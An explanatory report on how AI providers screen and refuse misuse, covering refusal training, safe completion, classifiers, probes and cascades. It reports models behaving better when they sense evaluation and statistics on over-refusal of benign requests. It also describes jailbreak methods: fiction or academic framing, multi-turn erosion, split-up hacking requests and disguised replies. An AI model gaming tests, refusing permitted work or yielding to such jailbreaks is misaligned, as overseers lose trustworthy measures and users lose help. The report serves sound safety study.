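# Detecting and refusing misuse of generative AI for cheating, harassment, intimate deepfakes and weapon designs

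## The four kinds of misuse and the path a request takes

Generative AI systems produce text, pictures, code and three-dimensional designs on request. Most requests are ordinary, but some people want help with something that hurts another person or breaks a rule, and the companies that run these systems try to recognise and stop such requests. This report covers four kinds of misuse: cheating in exams, harassment, fabricated nude images of real people, and designs for firearms or their parts. The most important companies here are OpenAI (which makes ChatGPT), Anthropic (Claude), Google (Gemini) and xAI (Grok), which recently changed its name to SpaceXSI. Makers of 3D printers and design software also face the firearms problem, but they usually receive a file rather than a written request.

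### What makes each one a misuse

A student photographs a question during an online chemistry exam and asks a chatbot to solve it. Nothing in the question shows that the student is cheating, since another student may have sent the same question the night before as revision, and a good tutor would have answered it. The harm depends entirely on where and when the student uses the help. This makes cheating the clearest example of a *dual-use request*, one whose wording is the same whether the purpose is harmful or legitimate.

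Insulting messages become harassment when a real person receives them and does not want them, and usually when they are repeated. For example, a man might ask for thirty insulting messages to a former colleague, each in a different voice so that they seem to come from thirty people. A single rude message could be a joke between friends or a line in a novel. The evidence of an unwilling target or of repetition may be spread across weeks of separate conversations, or lie outside the product.

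Suppose the man uploads a holiday photo of the same colleague and asks an image editor to remove her clothes. The result would be an *intimate deepfake*, a fabricated nude or sexual image of a real person made without that person's consent. Software cannot reliably determine from a picture whether the person is real or has consented, since an invented face can look as real as a photographed one and consent isn't visible in an image. If the person shown is under 18, consent makes no difference, and providers treat the image as child sexual abuse material.

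With weapon designs, most of the evidence is in the object requested. A printable file of a pistol frame is the same file whether a hobbyist or someone else asks for it. Whether the design is lawful depends on the user's location, because some jurisdictions let private individuals make firearms at home, while others make it a serious crime.

### One request, stage by stage

Take the thirty messages, and suppose the man uses a hosted chatbot, one that runs on the company's own servers, so that every word passes through the company's machines. (With an *open-weight model*, whose files anyone can download and run, most of what follows falls away.)

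The company's *usage policy*, the published rules on what users may not do with the product, already forbids harassment when the man types his request. The policy can't detect misuse by itself, but it covers more than any software can because it also applies to what people do after they close the window, including whether the man sends the messages and whether the student hands in the answer.

The company has also trained the model to decline some requests. In a *refusal*, the model itself declines all or part of a request. It works from the whole conversation, so the colleague's name, the stated reason and the request for thirty different voices all affect the reply. But much of this context comes from the user, who can lie. *Our commitment to community safety* (OpenAI, 2026) describes partial refusal for questions about violence, where the model may discuss the subject but should leave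 out operational detail. Training can also go too far and cause *over-refusal*, in which the model declines a harmless request.

When the man presses enter, a separate program called a *classifier* may check the prompt. A classifier scores a prompt, reply, image or file for rule violations, and blocks or flags anything that scores above a *threshold* the company sets. According to Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025), its classifiers are versions of Claude, each set up to detect a specific type of violation, and several can run at once. When an item scores high, the company can give the model extra instructions that steer its reply, and it stops the reply entirely only in a narrow set of cases.

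A check at this point examines what the user submitted before the model generates anything. This matters most for images, where the uploaded photo and the written edit request may each be harmless alone. Companies also use *hash matching*, which compares an uploaded file's digital fingerprint with those of known illegal or banned files. It works well on old material. According to Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026), 12,614 of the company's 15,079 reports of child sexual abuse material and exploitation in the first half of 2026 came from hash matching. But it can't catch a newly fabricated nude, because the image's fingerprint isn't on any list yet.

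The model generates output only at this stage, and its trained refusal either takes effect or fails. If it fails, an output classifier can still check the result. Because it checks the finished output, it can catch a violating image that came from a bland prompt and allow a harmless one that came from a lurid prompt. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* describes checks at each of these points. A language model screens the request before it goes to the image generator, and a second model monitors all text and images going in, then checks the finished picture before the user gets it.

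If the man instead asks for one mildly unpleasant message a day, each request passes, and the company needs account-level review, which looks across a user's conversations. *Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization*, by Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues, gives the example of a request to click a button on a website, which might be a software test or one of thousands of clicks in a scheme to defraud advertisers. A classifier that turns each interaction into a single number cannot distinguish the two. In their method at Anthropic, a language model summarises every interaction in a few hundred tokens (word fragments), then summarises those summaries, typically for one user at a time, into a report that cites the exchanges behind it. Staff compared the lower-level summaries with the originals and judged 96% accurate enough, and 98% complete enough, to decide whether harm was present.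 The reports on whole accounts are harder to grade because they involve more inference, and the team relied on reviewers to check them against the cited exchanges and a random sample of others. The system also flagged attempts to buy ingredients for explosives, a harm nobody had listed for it.

A small fraction of traffic then goes to human reviewers, who can judge intent in a way that automated scoring does not allow. At OpenAI, reviewers see the flagged exchange, the conversation around it and any relevant pattern of behaviour over time. They can dismiss the flag, find a violation or escalate the case for closer investigation. Human review is slow, and it means a stranger reads a private conversation.

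If the reviewers confirm a serious violation, the company can ban the account. OpenAI also bans the user's other accounts and tries to stop new ones, which no filter on single messages could do. A further step is *referral*, in which a provider reports a user to police on its own initiative rather than in response to a legal demand. OpenAI does this when conversations indicate an imminent and credible risk of harm to others. Thirty insults would probably not meet that test. Reports of suspected child sexual exploitation go separately to the CyberTipline, the US clearing house for such cases.

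This path is poorly suited to detecting cheating. No stage has access to the exam timetable, and even a reviewer with the student's entire chat history may be unable to tell studying for an exam from cheating on it.

### Why most flags can be wrong

Two measures of how well a screening stage works are *recall*, the share of violating items it catches, and the *false positive rate*, the share of harmless items it wrongly flags. *AutoMonitor-Bench* (2026), a test of language models as monitors of misbehaviour, reports a "miss rate", which is one minus recall, and a "false alarm rate", which is the same as the false positive rate. Lowering a classifier's threshold raises recall and generally raises the false positive rate too.

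*Precision* is the share of flagged items that truly break the rule. People often take it for the false positive rate turned upside down. It also depends on the *base rate*, which is how common violating items are among all the items screened:

precision = (recall × base rate) / (recall × base rate + false positive rate × (1 − base rate))

The top line is the violations caught, as a share of all traffic. The bottom line is everything flagged, rightly or wrongly.

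In a hypothetical case, one request in 10,000 violates the policy, and the classifier has 95% recall and a 0.5% false positive rate. Out of a million requests, 100 are violations, and the classifier catches 95 of them. It also flags about 5,000 of the 999,900 harmless requests. Only 95 of the roughly 5,095 flags are correct, so precision is about 1.9%. Perfect recall would raise precision only to 2.0%, while cutting the false positive rate to 0.05% would raise it to about 16%.

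A false positive rate of half a percent is a realistic order of magnitude. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (2026) tested a monitor that looks for hacking misuse in a model's internal activity, and at one setting it flagged 0.56% of benign coding sessions. A session is longer than a single request, so the comparison is loose. The paper also included a test on 1,000 harmful requests and 750 benign ones. On that mixture, the invented classifier would have a precision of 99.6%, solely because the base rate is different. Precision on a test set full of violations is therefore almost useless for predicting precision on live traffic. OpenAI gives a related warning about its image tests, saying that it wrote the prompts to provoke violations and that the results do not indicate how often such prompts arise in ordinary use.

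Precision can also vary within one system. In *Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026)*, a classifier of security incidents had 93% precision in its best category and 13% in its worst. A company that quotes one figure for "harmful content" may be averaging over a similar spread.

Companies run checks in sequence because the first classifier narrows the requests to a much smaller pool, in which 1.9% are violations instead of 0.01%. A second check with the same invented error rates would raise precision to about 78% but lower overall recall to about 90%. These figures optimistically assume that the two checks make independent mistakes. If a crime novelist's dialogue sets off one classifier, it will often set off the next.

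It also affects what a company should do with a flag. If the hypothetical classifier only withholds a reply, about 5,000 harmless requests per million fail, which is irritating. If it bans people automatically, most of those it bans have done nothing wrong. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* allows for this, stating that running into a real-time block does not by itself indicate a violation.

Published data on bans do not show how often bans are mistaken. Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts between January and June 2026, received 398,000 appeals and reversed 42,000 bans, or about 11% of the number of appeals. People who know they broke the rules may not appeal, but innocent people may also move to another chatbot instead of appealing. The total also combines bans made for different reasons, and Anthropic's *Safeguards warnings and appeals* lists opening an account from an unsupported location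 as one of them.

### How four companies word the rules

Usage policies are the easiest part of this system to inspect. Researchers at a Stanford University centre surveyed ten leading developers in 2023 and found that all ten published rules on use, but only three disclosed how they enforced them, according to Stanford CRFM's *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* (2024). Google, for example, now outlines its enforcement on its *Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy* help page, which describes automated systems with human review, notices to users, restrictions for repeated violations and a way to appeal.

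The companies' current policies differ widely in age. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026) took effect on 20 November 2026. Anthropic's policy dates from 12 November, according to ConductAtlas, a service that tracks policy changes. Google's *Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy* (2024) has not changed since December 2024. xAI's rules took effect in August and now appear as SpaceXSI's *Acceptable Use Policy* (2026). Elon Musk had folded xAI into SpaceX, and he renamed the unit in October after President Trump called for the term "Super Intelligence" (Chu, 2026, *Elon Musk rebrands SpaceXAI following Trump directive*).

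| Company | Cheating | Harassment | Intimate deepfakes | Weapon designs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | "Academic dishonesty" | Threats, intimidation, harassment, defamation | Non-consensual intimate content | Development, procurement or use, including conventional weapons |
| Anthropic | Plagiarism; submitting AI-assisted work without permission or attribution | Bullying, humiliating or harassing people; coordinating harassment | Making, sharing or threatening to share them; building tools for the purpose | Designing, producing, modifying or testing weapons |
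| Google | No specific clause | Harassment, bullying, intimidation, insults | Non-consensual intimate imagery | No specific clause; a general ban on facilitating illegal activity |
| SpaceXSI | No specific clause | Stalking and doxing (exposing private details); a general ban on abusive activity | "Undressing or nudifying real persons" | Biological, chemical and mass-destruction weapons only |

Only OpenAI and Anthropic address cheating directly. OpenAI lists it among uses that interfere with people's ability to get an education, and Anthropic lists it as a kind of fraud. An older Anthropic policy also used the phrase "academic dishonesty". The current wording defines cheating by permission and attribution, which suits an offence that depends on the setting, since help that a teacher allows is not a violation. Google forbids passing off generated content as solely human work in order to deceive,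 and SpaceXSI forbids misleading others about the use of AI. A student who submits a chatbot's essay as their own would arguably break both rules. It is less clear whether a student who uses a chatbot to answer a multiple-choice question would.

The four come closest to agreement on intimate deepfakes. SpaceXSI's clause is the most concrete, and it does not mention consent, which is the hardest fact for software to establish.

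The policies differ most on firearms. Anthropic bans designing weapons, with no stated exception for lawful makers, but bans acquiring them only when that is illegal. A licensed gunsmith could therefore break Anthropic's rules without breaking any law. Google's policy covers guns only through its general clause on illegal activity, but the separate *Policy guidelines for the Gemini app* list guides for building weapons among the things Gemini should not produce. Under SpaceXSI's policy, a request for a pistol frame would have to fall under the general clauses on illegal content or harm to people, so the answer could depend on where the user lives.

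## How models are trained to refuse

Publishing a usage policy changes nothing inside the model. A language model first learns to predict text from an enormous body of writing. That writing includes insults, burglars' memoirs and gun manuals, so the model can produce more of the same. Companies train it to decline afterwards, and they can keep a copy that never learned to. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes a "helpful-only" version with no safeguards, and the company uses a model of this type to play the attacker in its security tests. (Fable and Mythos are the same model. Fable is the public product, and Mythos has looser safeguards for vetted customers.)

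### From written rules to trained behaviour

Training a model to refuse starts with written rules. OpenAI sets out its general principles in the Model Spec. For each category of risky request, such as illicit wrongdoing, erotic content or privacy, it also has a detailed specification that defines which answers break the rules.

The next step is to turn the rules into training examples. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI does this. The method builds on *deliberative alignment*, which OpenAI used for its o1 and o3 models to teach them to reason over the rules before answering. Engineers attach the relevant specification to a request and tell an existing reasoning model (one that writes out its working before it replies) to consult the rules first. That model produces reasoning and an answer, and another model, which also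 has the specification, discards the example if the answer is unsafe. The engineers then remove the specification and train the new model on the request, the reasoning and the answer. Because the reasoning still refers to the rules, the new model has to learn their content to reproduce it, and can later apply them without seeing them in the conversation.

Reinforcement learning follows this stage, which is known as supervised fine-tuning. The model writes its own answers to many requests, a grader scores them, and training makes the high-scoring answers more likely. The grader is usually another model. The standard method trains it on people's preferences between pairs of answers, but some developers use AI judgments instead of human ones. OpenAI has split its policy into separate clauses so that a grader can give more specific feedback. In refusal training, the grader gives higher scores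 when the model correctly chooses whether to comply or decline.

All of this produces a habit learned from examples. It is most reliable on requests that resemble the examples, and nothing guarantees it elsewhere.

### One question under two methods

Suppose someone asks which methods car thieves find most effective. The person could be a worried owner, a crime novelist or a thief. Under OpenAI's older policy, the model refused outright if it judged that the question was, or too closely resembled, a request for advice or instructions for wrongdoing. Otherwise it answered in full. Depending on how it read the question, the model might refuse to help an owner or give a thief a complete answer.

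Whether a model refuses could depend heavily on the wording of the request. Yuan and colleagues asked o3 in two ways for the electrical figures needed to set off a small pyrotechnic charge from a distance. The model supplied the figures and a list of parts when the request read like a technical exercise, but refused in one line when the request stated the aim more bluntly.

OpenAI's later approach, *safe completion*, which it introduced with GPT-5 in August 2025, grades the harm in the answer instead. The test is whether a reply would materially lower the barrier to a harmful act. For the car-theft question, the policy allows a broad overview of commonly known methods and nothing more detailed. The fine-tuning examples now show three types of response: a full answer, a general answer that leaves out operational detail, and a refusal that gives a reason and suggests alternatives. During reinforcement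 learning the grader gives each answer a safety score and a helpfulness score, both between 0 and 1, and multiplies them:

reward = helpfulness × safety

An answer can earn a high helpfulness score by doing what the user asked or by offering a useful alternative. In the car-theft example, with invented scores, a step-by-step guide to defeating a particular lock might get 1.0 for helpfulness and 0 for safety, for a reward of 0. A flat refusal might get 0.1 for helpfulness and 1.0 for safety, for a reward of 0.1. A general overview with advice on protecting a car might get 0.6 and 1.0, for a reward of 0.6, so training pushes the model towards the overview. The user's intent affects the answer only if he reveals it. If he says he wants to steal his neighbour's car tonight, the policy calls for a polite refusal, even of information it would otherwise allow.

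Multiplying the safety and helpfulness scores lets an answer make up for being slightly unsafe by being more helpful. An answer with a safety score of 0.7 and full marks for helpfulness would earn 0.7 and beat the clean overview. The formula rules out only answers that score zero for safety. How much this matters depends on how harshly the grader marks borderline answers. One result in the paper is consistent with this concern. On openly malicious requests for illicit help, a model trained with safe completion was slightly less safe than an otherwise identical model trained to refuse, although the team thought the extra failures were probably minor.

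The results favour safe completion. The team took about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT traffic, more than half of them about illicit wrongdoing, and had an AI grader assess four answers to each. The safe-completion model was safer than a matched refusal-trained model on dual-use requests, and the two were about equal on clearly benign or clearly malicious requests. GPT-5 Thinking scored 9 percentage points higher than o3 on dual-use requests and 10 points higher on malicious ones, but those two models differ in many other ways.

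The reported gains in helpfulness should be discounted somewhat, because the four-point scale gave a flat refusal the lowest mark by definition. Human reviewers who had not seen OpenAI's rules provide a better check. On 2,000 prompts about illicit behaviour, they rated 90% of the safe-completion model's answers safe, against 87% for its counterpart. The share they considered clearly unsafe was a third lower. They also found the safe-completion model more helpful in 53% of comparisons and less helpful in 30%.

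Safe completion can make models less helpful to legitimate users. When GPT-5 received the innocuous version of the pyrotechnics question, it withheld every figure, pointed to safety standards and manufacturers' data, and offered to draft a checklist. A licensed fireworks operator would have got more help from o3. In this case, safe completion is hard to distinguish from a polite refusal. *ALTSTEER* (2026) aims for that kind of refusal. It keeps the boundary at which a model refuses, but steers the refusals towards explanation and constructive alternatives.

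Safe completion works best for information that becomes more dangerous as it becomes more detailed. It is less useful against harassment. If someone asks for thirty insulting messages to send to a former colleague, a model can't write a safe, general version, because the insults are themselves the harm. It can only decline and propose something else, such as a letter setting out the person's grievance.

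### How companies score refusals

A company measures refusal by sending the model requests that break its policy and counting the replies that do not help. Anthropic tests single messages across 16 policy areas in seven languages and calls the result the harmless response rate. It also tests benign requests in the same areas and languages to find the over-refusal rate.

Anthropic reports both rates for two settings. On the API, which developers use to build their own products, the model runs without extra instructions. On claude.ai, the consumer site, it receives a *system prompt*, instructions that the company places before every conversation.

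| Model | Harmless replies to harmful requests, API | The same, claude.ai | Refusals of benign requests, API | The same, claude.ai |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 94.67% | 99.53% | 0% | 0.34% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 96.34% | 98.54% | 0.09% | 0.47% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 96.67% | 99.20% | 0.59% | 1.54% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 96.94% | 99.54% | 0.01% | 0.59% |

These figures date from September 2026. Anthropic has since released Fable 5.2 (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026).

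Fable 5.1 did worst on harmful requests when it ran without a system prompt. Most of its shortfall against Opus 5 came from questions about illegal drugs, with smaller contributions from disordered eating and targeted violence. The model typically refused the explicit request but then gave related practical details. In one scenario, it declined to name an injection dose but described how to make an injection safer. Anthropic grades strictly and counted such replies as failures, even though many discouraged drug use. A public-health worker might well have passed them. The score therefore depends on the grader's standard as well as the model's behaviour, and because it averages 16 areas, it is a poor measure of how well the model handles harassment.

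OpenAI builds its test prompts differently, around difficult cases from real use in which its existing models were not yet giving ideal responses. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) calls these tests Production Benchmarks. OpenAI adopted them because its earlier standard tests had become too easy to distinguish one model from the next. The main measure is the share of responses and actions that do not violate its safety policies. Astra matched or beat its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, across the safety evaluations. As with its image tests, OpenAI warns that the error rates do not represent average traffic. It also says that scores from older system cards are generally not comparable because the policies, graders and prompts keep changing. Comparing OpenAI's scores with Anthropic's would be even less meaningful.

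The harmless response rate of 94.67% applies only to harmful requests, so it doesn't mean that one in twenty of all replies is harmful. In the earlier hypothetical, with 100 harmful requests in a million, the model would help with about five. This estimate assumes that real harmful requests are as difficult as the test prompts and that people ask only once.

The companies also test the model on its own, without the other safeguards in the finished product. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) lists model training alongside safeguards that operate while the model runs and enforcement against accounts after launch. A poor refusal score therefore overstates how much harmful output reaches users of a hosted chatbot. The score is a much better guide for an open-weight model, which may run with no other safeguards.

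Tests can also err in the other direction, making a model look safer than it is, if the model recognises that it is being tested and behaves better as a result. In *Claude Opus 4.6*, the blogger thezvi quotes Anthropic's finding that the model cooperated with misuse modestly more often when researchers suppressed its internal representations of being under evaluation. The tendency to notice tests seems to be growing. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) draws on the company's audits of general behaviour, which are separate from its refusal tests. Investigators linked the model's awareness of a test to a concrete choice it made in 43% of the transcripts for Mythos 5.2, up from 35% for Mythos 5.1. cheema criticises Anthropic for giving little or no estimate of how much this awareness changes the model's behaviour.

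### Harmless requests that models refuse

Tests for over-refusal contain requests that look more harmful than they are. Researchers built the early ones in 2023 and 2024, when a model might refuse to explain how to kill a frozen computer program. An and colleagues (2024), for example, generated such "pseudo-harmful" prompts automatically. Anthropic's current set consists of requests on sensitive subjects that a model should answer. Yuan and colleagues also tested for over-refusal by mixing benign lookalikes into a set of 620 prompts about biological risks.

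Recent Claude models refuse almost none of Anthropic's benign requests, as the table shows, so the test no longer reveals much difference between them. People who use the products can see far more refusals. According to *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*, evaluators found that Fable 5 refused about 35% of the tasks in a benchmark of long tasks. Refusals like these come from separate classifiers. Anthropic later cut the classifiers' biology blocks by about 85%, according to Constantin (2026) in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*.

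Making a model refuse more strictly generally makes it refuse more harmless requests too, just as lowering a classifier's threshold blocks more of them. All four models in the table gave fewer harmful replies on claude.ai, where they had the system prompt, but also refused more harmless requests there. Fable 5.1's rate of harmful replies to harmful requests fell from 5.33% to 0.47%, while its refusal rate for harmless requests rose from zero to 0.34%.

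That trade-off looks better in the test than it would in actual use, because harmless requests are far more common than harmful ones. Suppose a million people ask about sensitive subjects and 1% of them want something harmful. If the test rates carried over exactly, the system prompt would prevent about 490 harmful replies and cause about 3,400 needless refusals, or roughly seven for each harmful reply prevented. Most people would probably accept that ratio for weapon designs, but it's less clear that they would for rude messages.

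The same tradeoff appeared when Anthropic tested its coding agent on cybersecurity requests. Anthropic reports that Sonnet 5 refused malicious requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6 but also refused more legitimate ones.

A better model can give fewer harmful replies while also refusing fewer benign requests. On claude.ai, Fable 5.1 did better on both measures than Opus 5 or Sonnet 5. OpenAI reports what it calls a Pareto improvement for Astra, meaning a gain on one measure without a loss on the other. OpenAI's evaluations also indicate that Astra adds fewer excessive or judgmental caveats.

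OpenAI also trained Astra to be more cautious, and to treat a wider range of dual-use requests as risky, when the company has flagged a user as potentially high risk. Users it believes are under 18 face stricter limits too. Everyone else keeps the more permissive settings, although this depends on the company flagging the right people.

### Where trained refusal fails

A model has only the user's word for much of the context of a request. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 accepted unverifiable claims of authorisation somewhat more readily than Opus 5. Its reviewers also saw Mythos 5.1 help in some conversations before establishing what the help was for.

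Missing context can defeat stronger safeguards as well. Trajectory Labs, an outside contractor, spent about 74 hours testing Fable 5.1's safeguards against use in hacking. The testers never got a complete working attack from Fable 5.1 alone, and the safeguards blocked requests that stated the overall aim. But in ten sessions the model gave help that Anthropic's policy permits, because each request looked defensive or educational on its own. In four of those sessions the testers got a working attack after a less capable model supplied the critical parts. Better training on individual requests would not have prevented this, because each answer was acceptable on its own.

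The way a request is phrased affects whether a model refuses, even when the harmful content is explicit. Mythos 5.1 was slightly more likely than its predecessor to speak in the voice of a violent extremist if the user presented the request as an academic or historical exercise. Anthropic had noticed a similar weakness in Opus 5 when requests were framed as fiction or role-play. Safe completion should help in principle because it grades the reply rather than the framing, but a grader still has to decide whether a fictional villain is too convincing.

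Refusals can also weaken over a long conversation. To test for this, Anthropic's policy experts write a user persona with goals and tactics, and a Claude model plays that user over many turns. In the child-safety tests on the API, Fable 5.1 responded harmlessly to 99.90% of single harmful messages but behaved appropriately throughout only 84% (±6 points) of the long conversations. The gap exaggerates the decline because the two tests use different rubrics and one bad turn can make a whole conversation fail. But reviewers also saw in the transcripts that the model sometimes relaxed a limit it had already set. With the claude.ai system prompt, the score for long conversations rose to 100%.

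OpenAI has a safeguard, which it calls safety context, for harm that becomes apparent only over several conversations. It combines the warning signs from each, so the model's decision depends partly on information from outside the current conversation, much as account-level review does. OpenAI tested Astra with and without safety context on difficult cases involving self-harm and violence, and reports significant gains over earlier models on all of those tests.

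Attackers can also try repeatedly. OpenAI runs a test in which an automated attacker holds a conversation with the model, adapts to its answers and gets a fixed number of attempts. The model passes only if it withstands all of them. If each attempt had an independent 1% chance of success, the model would have about a 37% chance (0.99^100) of withstanding 100 attempts. Real attempts are not independent, because a model that resists one approach will often resist a close variant. Still, a model that almost always refuses a single attempt can offer poor protection against someone who makes many. OpenAI says Astra did better than earlier models on this test, against attackers that differed from those in its training.

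The published scores make it harder to assess how refusals vary by language. Anthropic combines Arabic, English, French, Hindi, Korean, Mandarin Chinese and Russian into one figure, which would hide a weakness in any one of them. The company acknowledges that the quality of Claude's output varies by language, so its refusals may well vary too. This test does not include Spanish, Bengali or Swahili, so it does not measure whether Claude refuses a harasser who writes in those languages.

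## How classifiers screen requests and replies

A model trained to refuse misuse can still comply, so companies that host their own models also use classifiers to screen requests and replies. A company can retrain a classifier, replace it or lower its threshold without changing the model. The best-documented examples come from Anthropic, which built them to block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. There is much less evidence about classifiers for cheating, harassment, intimate deepfakes or firearms.

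### How a text classifier learns a rule

To build a text classifier, a developer first draws up a list of categories, such as harassment, sexual content and weapons. The developer then gathers and labels examples of text that breaks the rules for each category and text that doesn't. For a traditional classifier, people curate thousands of these examples by hand, according to OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025). Training adjusts the classifier until its scores agree with the labels.

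The finished classifier gives each new message a score for every category. In an invented example, an insult aimed at a colleague scores 0.85 for harassment, 0.03 for sexual content and 0.01 for weapons. If the company has set its harassment threshold at 0.7, the system flags the message. The company might set a lower threshold for nerve agents, where a single miss could be disastrous, than for insults, which often turn up in jokes and fiction.

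The harmless examples in a classifier's training data matter as much as the harmful ones. If every example containing the word "firearm" is labeled "unsafe", the classifier learns to react to the word and will block a law student's question about gun licensing. Developers therefore include harmless examples that use the same vocabulary. Few people write such examples spontaneously, which is one reason developers now generate them with language models.

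### The main designs

OpenAI's Moderation API scores the text a developer sends it against a fixed set of categories that OpenAI has defined. Such classifiers are fast, need little computing power and can be very accurate. But they learn the rules from labelled examples and never receive the written policy as input, so changing the policy requires new labels and retraining.

Open guard models are language models that anyone can download and use to screen another model's prompts and replies. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), a technical report on one of them, credits the earlier Llama Guard with establishing the approach, in which a model reads a prompt or reply and assigns it to a category from a list of risks. With a guard model, a small company can screen an open-weight model on its own servers.

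OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard models, which are also free to download, take a written policy and the text to be judged. They reason about how the policy applies, then return a verdict and their reasoning. OpenAI's *User guide for gpt-oss-safeguard* tells developers to supply their own categories, definitions and thresholds. For example, a gaming forum could write a rule about discussing cheats and change it the same day.

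This flexibility takes a lot of computing. OpenAI uses a similar internal tool, Safety Reasoner, and in some launches safety reasoning has taken up as much as 16% of total computing. The company also found that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good labelled examples can outperform gpt-oss-safeguard. Safety reasoning makes most sense when a rule is new or changes often, or when there are too few examples to train a classifier.

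Anthropic's design falls between the two. Its engineers write the rules in plain language, as they would for a policy-reading model, but a language model then turns them into training examples for a conventional classifier. Changing a rule still requires retraining, but nobody has to collect and label thousands of new messages first.

### Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers

In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) tried to stop *universal jailbreaks*. A jailbreak is a way of wording or disguising a request so that the safeguards fail, and a universal one works on the great majority of questions in a subject. The team was especially worried about universal jailbreaks because making a chemical weapon takes many steps, and a novice would need reliable help with nearly all of them.

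The "constitution" is a list of forbidden and permitted topics. The forbidden topics are acquiring, producing and weaponising certain toxic chemicals, while the permitted ones include school chemistry, common medicines and the chemistry of cooking. A helpful-only model, the kind without refusal training, writes requests and replies for every topic. Software then translates, paraphrases and disguises them to add variety. Leaving out the examples from the permitted list made the classifiers much worse at stopping attacks. They distinguished forbidden from permitted topics less clearly, so the engineers had to set the threshold higher to avoid blocking ordinary users.

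Anthropic trained two classifiers on this material. The input classifier checks the prompt. The output classifier estimates after every token whether the complete reply will be harmful, and stops the reply as soon as its score crosses a threshold. Users can therefore read the reply as it is generated, but some harmful text may appear before the cut-off. The team examined the truncated replies from about 10,000 attacks and found that harmful information had already appeared in 1.17% of attempts.

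Anthropic invited 405 outside testers to attack an early prototype, and about 183 took an active part. It offered up to $15,000 for a jailbreak that would extract answers to ten forbidden questions. After more than 3,000 hours of testing, none of the 113 reports submitted had all ten answers with even half the detail that an unprotected model would give. But the prototype also refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on claude.ai, which made it unusable as a product. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* later reported that a bug-bounty programme had found one universal jailbreak.

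The better-known results come from a second version, which covered only chemical weapons. The engineers set its thresholds to catch as many attacks as possible within fixed limits on false positives. One limit allowed false positives to rise by at most half a percentage point on multi-turn conversations from WildChat, a public collection of real exchanges with ChatGPT. The team created about 10,000 synthetic attacks to test this version, including 5,681 that used techniques absent from the training data. Attacks succeeded 86% of the time against a model with refusal training alone and 4.4% of the time with the classifiers. Running the classifiers increased compute by 23.7%.

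The 86% comes from a test made up of attacks known to work on an unprotected system, because the team had thrown out those that failed against a helpful-only model. It does not mean that Claude usually answered questions about chemical weapons. In a sample of prompts from the prototype's testers, many of whom had softened their questions, only 14% succeeded against the model with refusal training. The prototype's two classifiers cut that to 0.5%. The reduction is large in both cases, but the starting rate depends mainly on who wrote the attacks.

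Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* reports that, with classifiers screening the traffic, refusals rose by 0.38 percentage points in a sample of 5,000 ordinary claude.ai conversations, or about 19 extra refusals. The increase was not statistically significant, but this is weak reassurance for a service with millions of users, because a sample of that size cannot rule out a real increase. A rise of 0.38 percentage points would mean 3,800 extra refusals per million conversations.

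The classifiers would affect people who ask about chemistry more than other users. Sharma and colleagues took 1,000 chemistry conversations from WildChat and found that the model refused 3.6% of them by itself, while the classifiers blocked another 3.4%. The false positive rate was 1.5% on chemistry questions from MMLU, a general exam-style benchmark, but 26% on the graduate-level questions in GPQA. A system with a rate of 0.38% across all users can therefore still block one in four questions from a specialist. Larger classifiers generally made fewer of these mistakes, and the team concluded that the smaller ones weren't good enough at chemistry.

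### Why cascades cut the cost

The 23.7% overhead arose because two fairly large classifiers processed every conversation. A *cascade* avoids this by running a lightweight screen on all traffic and sending only the suspicious part to a stronger model. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) traces the idea to a 2001 system for detecting objects in pictures, whose lightweight first layer discarded most of the image regions that contained nothing of interest.

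The average cost per conversation is:

cost = cost of the screen + share escalated × cost of the stronger classifier

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a cascade at Anthropic whose first stage used about a third as much compute as the second and escalated roughly 10% of traffic. If the second-stage classifier uses 1 unit of compute per conversation, the cascade uses about 0.33 + 0.10 × 1 = 0.43 units on average, less than half of what running the second-stage classifier on everything would use.

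The second stage reviews only the conversations that the first stage flags, so it can correct false alarms but not missed attacks. The engineers therefore set the first threshold low enough to flag the vast majority of known attacks. OpenAI similarly uses a small classifier with high recall to pick out conversations about biology and self-harm, which Safety Reasoner then reviews.

In Anthropic's cascade, the lightweight screen accounted for about 77% of the remaining computation, so the team replaced it with a *linear probe*, which calculates a weighted sum of numbers that the chatbot already computes internally while it writes. Reusing these numbers means the probe adds very little computation. According to the paper, a probe for one open model needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, compared with 8 billion for a small separate classifier.

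A probe that reacts to every token could stop a reply because of one odd word. During training, the engineers averaged its scores over 16 consecutive tokens so that only sustained evidence of harm would count. They also found that the probe and the separate classifier tended to make different mistakes. The final system scores an escalated conversation by combining the two, with a weight of 0.55 on the probe and 0.45 on the classifier.

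The new system also fixes a weakness in the first one, which judged prompts and replies separately. Attackers had found ways to disguise a reply so that it looked innocent unless read together with the prompt. Such disguises make the chatbot less capable. Two of them cut Claude Opus 4's score on a set of graduate-level science questions from 74% to 32% and 49%, but future ones might reduce its ability less. Anthropic responded with an *exchange classifier*, which reads the reply in the context of the prompt.

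The team tested each stage of this development. A "serious vulnerability" here means an attack that got useful answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions.

| System | Computing cost relative to the older design | Serious vulnerabilities per 1,000 attack attempts | Share of live queries refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100% | 0.0187 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150% | 0.0089 | 0.038% |
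| Two-stage cascade | 27.8% | 0.0088 | 0.036% |
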